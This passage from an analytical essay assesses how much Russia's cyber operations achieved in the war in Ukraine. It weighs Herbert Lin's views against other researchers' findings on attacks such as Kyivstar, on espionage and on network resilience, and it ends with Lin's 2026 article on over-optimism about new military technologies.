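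The timing of the attacks offers more evidence, though it is weaker. By the autumn of 2022, Russia's attempt at a quick victory had failed, its army was in retreat and its missiles were hitting the power grid, so most of its reasons for restraint inside Ukraine no longer applied. If Russia had been holding a large reserve of cyber weapons for a decisive moment, this would have been a good time to use it, especially since such weapons lose value as companies fix the software flaws they exploit. The known attacks that autumn were more frequent than in the summer, but only the one on the substation was technically ambitious.

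The Kyivstar attack of December 2023 destroyed thousands of virtual servers, and Kott and colleagues write that full service took up to a week to return. Russian hackers could evidently still do serious damage to a national network, but they had needed months inside it first. For Ukraine, the evidence favours limited capacity over a deliberate decision to hold back, much as Lin suggested in his CISAC notice. His speculation about the West is harder to check, because Russia still feared retaliation after it had lost hope of a quick victory.

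## What Lin concluded about cyber power in war, and how it has held up

In the 2023 podcast, Lin said that Russia's cyber operations had fallen short of most predictions even though Russia had tried. He did not say that cyber operations are useless in war or that another attacker would do as badly. The three reasons he gave in the CISAC notice don't imply either claim, because they are all specific to this war. A more capable attacker facing a less prepared victim might get very different results.

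Lin also suggested a way to judge a cyberattack when his host on the Hoover Institution podcast wondered whether the attack on the European Investment Bank's website was a shot across the bow. Lin replied that such a shot implies the next one will hit the ship. Nobody knew whether the hackers could disrupt the bank's business, and an attack on the website alone was "a minor inconvenience at best". By this standard, the number of attacks matters much less than whether any of them stops the victim from working. Most of the defacements and denial-of-service attacks of 2022 would not meet that standard.

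According to *Chronology of Cyber Aspects of the War in Ukraine* (Byrne, 2022), Lin thought that Cyber Command's 2018 operation against the Internet Research Agency may have set a precedent for American strategy in this war. The operation blocked the agency's web access for several days around the midterm elections, under powers that President Trump and Congress had recently granted. If Cyber Command did something similar in 2022, the United States also used cyber power in the war, out of public view.

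In the podcast, Lin advised the United States on defence at home. Asked whether the government was as well prepared as it should be, he said no, "but we've never been". He supported the national cybersecurity strategy's plan to shift responsibility from users to the companies that make and run their software, and urged the administration not to delay.

### Whether cyber operations help armies

Lonergan and colleagues went further than Lin, writing that cyber operations "don't win wars". They found little evidence that these operations gave Russia an operational advantage in 2014 or 2022. Disappointing results in two campaigns eight years apart are harder to blame on bad luck or one hurried plan. But Russia was the attacker both times, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the results reflect the limits of cyber operations or those of the Russian state.

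Valeriano and Lonergan, two members of the same team, argued more generally in *The National Interest* that claims of decisive cyber effects on the battlefield lack empirical support. They recommended that the United States do more with its allies, citing hunt-forward missions in Estonia and Montenegro and joint work with Britain against ransomware groups. This advice fits Lin's view that American help may have strengthened Ukraine's networks.

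In *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion*, the political scientists Nadiya Kostyuk and Erik Gartzke (2022) argue from a pattern across many countries that cyber operations and military force are linked indirectly, through internet access. The usual theories assume a direct link, in which a government hacks either to support its troops or instead of sending them. In Kostyuk and Gartzke's account, the more internet access a country has, the more likely it is to be involved in cyber conflict, as attacker or target. They call this "indirect substitution" and, after rejecting several other explanations, use it to explain Russia's limited visible cyber effort.

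If they are right, there was little reason to expect a big invasion to bring an equally big cyber campaign. But a tendency across countries can't explain why a particular attack failed, such as the April 2022 attempt on the power grid. The timing also fits poorly with any theory that treats hacking and fighting as largely separate. Russian cyberattacks peaked around the day of the invasion, and Bateman found that even after their steep fall they stayed far above the pre-war level. The war clearly brought more of them, even if they did little to help the army.

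### The argument that outsiders missed the campaign

David Cattler and Daniel Black, then intelligence officials at NATO, took almost the opposite view in April 2022, calling cyber operations "Russia's biggest military success to date" in the war. Jeremy Fleming, the head of Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, said it was a fallacy that cyber had played no part, and Matt Olsen, a senior US Justice Department official, spoke of a "hot cyber war". Bateman says this camp saw a sweeping campaign that worked at key moments and served Moscow's aim of confusing and frightening Ukraine's government, army and population.

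These officials may have known about undisclosed attacks, so their view deserves some weight, but it is difficult to check. Bateman thinks people in this camp tend to seize on any sign that hackers and troops were acting together, however small the result. "Biggest success" was also a low bar in April 2022, when the Russian army had just retreated from Kyiv.

Black was more guarded in his IISS paper the following year, writing that the targets, effects and aims of the Russian operations "remain largely inscrutable even to the closest of outside observers". That supports the claim that outsiders had missed a lot, but it isn't evidence that the operations they missed had worked.

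Some of the disagreement comes from people using different standards. Sceptics often asked whether Russia had paralysed Ukraine, a very demanding test, while believers gave credit for coordination alone. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, was an early sceptic who said that cyber might influence the war "at the margins" but would not decide it. His view seems compatible with that of Cattler and Black, who wrote that no single domain of operations decides a war.

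Kerr collected descriptions of the cyber war that ranged from a "game changer" to something much less impressive. Lin compared the results with predictions, but this doesn't settle which description is right, because the predictions also varied, from "shock and awe" to orders arriving late.

### How Bateman measured the military effect

Bateman tried to avoid this problem by using existing military categories. He separated cyber "fires", meaning attacks that disrupt or destroy, from intelligence collection. In American doctrine, fires and intelligence are two of the seven functions a military force has to perform. For each of the two, he asked what Russia's cyber operations had contributed to its war effort.

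Lin judged cyber operations by their effects rather than by Russia's intentions, which outsiders usually can't determine. An outage at a telecom company might be an attempt to cut off commanders before a battle or make civilians miserable, or it might be an accident during a spying operation. He examined the most important operations one at a time, then compared their combined effect with what Russian forces were trying to achieve. He gave more weight to factual reports of break-ins than to a company's opinion that hackers and missile crews had coordinated.

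The method depends on the large assumption that the undetected operations were not many times more effective than the known ones. Cattler and Black might well have disputed that. Bateman tested this assumption where he could by looking for indirect traces. For example, if hackers had been giving artillery crews the live positions of Ukrainian units, the pattern of Russian fire might have shown it.

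Lin concluded that cyberattacks may have contributed modestly to the initial invasion. The first wave of wiper malware may have added to the chaos, although the organisations it hit reportedly suffered only limited disruption. Ordinary radio jamming gave Russian forces an advantage in the battle for Kyiv, but any benefit from the Viasat attack remains unconfirmed. Later attacks were fewer, less damaging and less inventive.

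Bateman estimated that kinetic weapons did "multiple orders of magnitude" more damage than cyberattacks to almost every type of target, which means at least a hundred times as much. He relied on public reports, and better data could change the figure a good deal. But even if he was off by a factor of ten, missiles and shells would still be at least ten times as destructive.

### Espionage as the main use

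Bateman thinks Russian hackers probably spent most of their effort on spying, and that this too did little for the army. Russian artillery seems to have found its targets mainly with drones, despite early claims that malware was revealing Ukrainian positions. Missile crews may have received some information from hackers, but in the few plausible cases it doesn't seem to have helped them choose targets. Bateman puts much of the blame on the people who should have used the intelligence. Russia's planning of the invasion and its conduct in occupied territory suggest that its leaders did not base key decisions on careful analysis.

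This finding is less certain than the one about attacks. Users notice when a network is destroyed, but a stolen document may affect a decision months later without anyone outside the Kremlin knowing. Bateman accepted that outsiders find intelligence collection harder to assess. He also considered it the greatest continuing cyber risk to Ukraine, because a single success, such as learning President Zelensky's location in real time, could matter more than hundreds of wiped computers.

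SWP, a German foreign-policy institute, reached a similar view of cyber operations from an American case. In Operation Glowing Symphony, US forces attacked the online infrastructure of the Islamic State group, which relied on digital services in dozens of countries. The Americans had to coordinate with allies and other governments, and the group quickly rebuilt what it had lost. An attack is also likely to reveal the hidden access it relied on, which the attacker then loses, while a spy can keep using that access until someone notices.

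### Advice for other militaries

The US doctrine that Lin quoted compares a cyberattack to artillery fire. Bateman's findings suggest that the comparison fails over time, because a hacking team usually can't attack again the next morning the way a gun crew with enough shells can. He advises militaries to ask whether they could sustain a useful rate of cyberattacks throughout a major war. They might need standing forces many times larger than in peacetime. They could call up reservists instead, but many would already be protecting networks at home.

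He suggests that a smaller force could attack in short waves, timed to match ground operations, and rebuild its tools in between. Otherwise it might do better to concentrate on spying and defence. Bateman notes that the United States and Israel have used cyber operations to help strike high-value targets, but even the best militaries seem to have succeeded mainly in narrow, carefully limited operations. He therefore thinks it is probably misleading to treat cyberspace as a "fifth domain" of war equal to land, sea, air and space. CSIS's *Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian War* predicts that commanders will launch fewer cyberattacks on military targets than people now expect, because they can't be sure of the effects.

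Lin's caution about generalising to other wars seems wise, because so much depends on geography and on who offers to help. According to the Carnegie Endowment's 2023 assessment, outsiders don't know what Russia and Ukraine expected from their own cyber operations, or how they judge success. Bateman uses Taiwan as an example of how another war could differ. China probably has a bigger cyber force than Russia but much less experience of launching attacks, so it might bungle the first wave. Taiwan has more advanced technology than Ukraine, but it is an island, so nobody could bring in replacement equipment by truck. Western companies with business in China might also hesitate to help.

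### Kyivstar and later attacks

The Kyivstar attack of December 2023, carried out by the GRU unit known as Sandworm, is the best test of Lin's doubts about Russian capability. It destroyed virtual servers, which exist only as software on larger machines. An intruder with enough access can delete many of them without touching any hardware, but the operator can rebuild them if it has kept good copies. Kott and colleagues credit Kyivstar's quick recovery to its advance planning.

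They use the case to distinguish security, which keeps attackers out, from resilience, which restores service after security fails. They think resilience was the main reason Russian cyberattacks achieved so little. Ukraine has hundreds of separate mobile and internet providers, so no single break-in can cut off communications across the country. The mobile operators also set up national roaming, which lets customers of a damaged network use another one.

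The argument is persuasive for most outages. Roaming works well when a missile has destroyed a phone mast, for example. But it normally requires the home operator to confirm who the customer is, so it works much less well when hackers have wiped that operator's central systems. One of the authors also works for Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, which has an interest in the country's reputation for resilience.

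By the standard Lin applied to the European bank, the attack on Kyivstar was serious, because it stopped a national company from doing its work. His suggestion that Russia may have been unable to mount a large attack is therefore too broad. Russia could mount one with months of preparation, but there is no sign that it could do so often, or when it suited the army. Kott and colleagues concluded in August 2024 that Russia's cyber operations had still not changed the course of the war, even though the attacks had become more frequent.

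Cyberattacks also disrupted Ukrainian state systems. In December 2024, one forced the Ministry of Justice to suspend its state registers, which hold records such as births, marriages and property ownership. Olha Stefanishyna, the justice minister at the time, blamed Russia, and full restoration took about a month. Officials could no longer say that every registry had kept operating. In March 2025, another attack took down Ukrainian Railways' online ticket sales. Passengers had to queue at stations, but the trains kept running. Both attacks disrupted civilian life but had no known effect on the fighting.

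Descriptions of the campaign still differed widely in 2025. *The Impact of the Russia-Ukraine Conflict on the Cloud Computing Risk Landscape* (2025) states that the war has "unequivocally demonstrated" that cyber operations are an integral part of conventional warfare and no longer an adjunct to it. Its evidence mostly concerns how widely Russia used them for espionage, disruption, destruction and influence, and how persistently it targeted energy, transport, telecommunications and government. This is compatible with Lin's verdict, because a military can use a tool constantly and still gain little from it.

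The same paper cites an official estimate of $176 billion in direct damage to Ukraine by the end of 2024. That figure covers the whole war, with no separate amount for cyberattacks.

The Atlantic Council's 2025 report warns against concluding from Russia's disappointing performance in the war that it is no longer dangerous. Russia's loose mix of state and private hackers may be bad at supporting an army on schedule but still good at causing harm elsewhere. In June 2023, Lin wondered whether "the gloves have come off" against the West. Logistics networks and aid organisations outside Ukraine have since emerged as weak points, but that doesn't show whether Moscow had earlier held back for the reason he guessed.

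### Lin on optimism about new weapons

Lin (2026) returned to the gap between promise and performance in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, an article for the *Texas National Security Review*. He argues that the US military often expects too much from new technology in the short term. His main examples are American weapons programmes, such as the Navy's electromagnetic rail gun. Supporters called the gun revolutionary, but the Navy cancelled it in 2021, after spending about $500 million over fifteen years, because the barrels wore out quickly and the gun needed too much power.

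He blames habits of thought, such as accepting weak evidence for what one hopes is true, along with a "can-do" military culture and competition for budgets. A programme manager who admits to problems may lose funding to a rival. Lin recommends independent technical reviews and funding that grows only as a project shows results, and he wants units in the field to experiment more with cheap equipment. He is similarly cautious about artificial intelligence, which he thinks people should judge case by case.

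The article mentions the war in Ukraine but does not extend Lin's earlier analysis of it. It notes that Russia's hypersonic missiles did not prove decisive there, and that new defence companies cite Ukraine's cheap drones as proof of their own approach. It discusses cyber operations only briefly, citing research by Heidi Demarest, Tyler Jost and Robert Schub. They found that military culture, more than expertise, was an important source of officials' optimism about using cyber operations to coerce other states. Lin infers that the same culture encourages optimism about the military value of cyberweapons.

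He also relies on Amara's Law, the futurist Roy Amara's observation that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. In the 1970s, for instance, government auditors criticised the satellite navigation system that became GPS because its intended users had not formally established a need for it. Troops in the 1991 Gulf War had to carry eight-kilogram receivers, but today almost every American military vehicle and weapon relies on GPS. Lin doesn't apply the law to cyberattacks. If the law does hold for them, the forecasts of early 2022 were too high, but that year's results may also be a poor guide to what cyberattacks will do in later wars.
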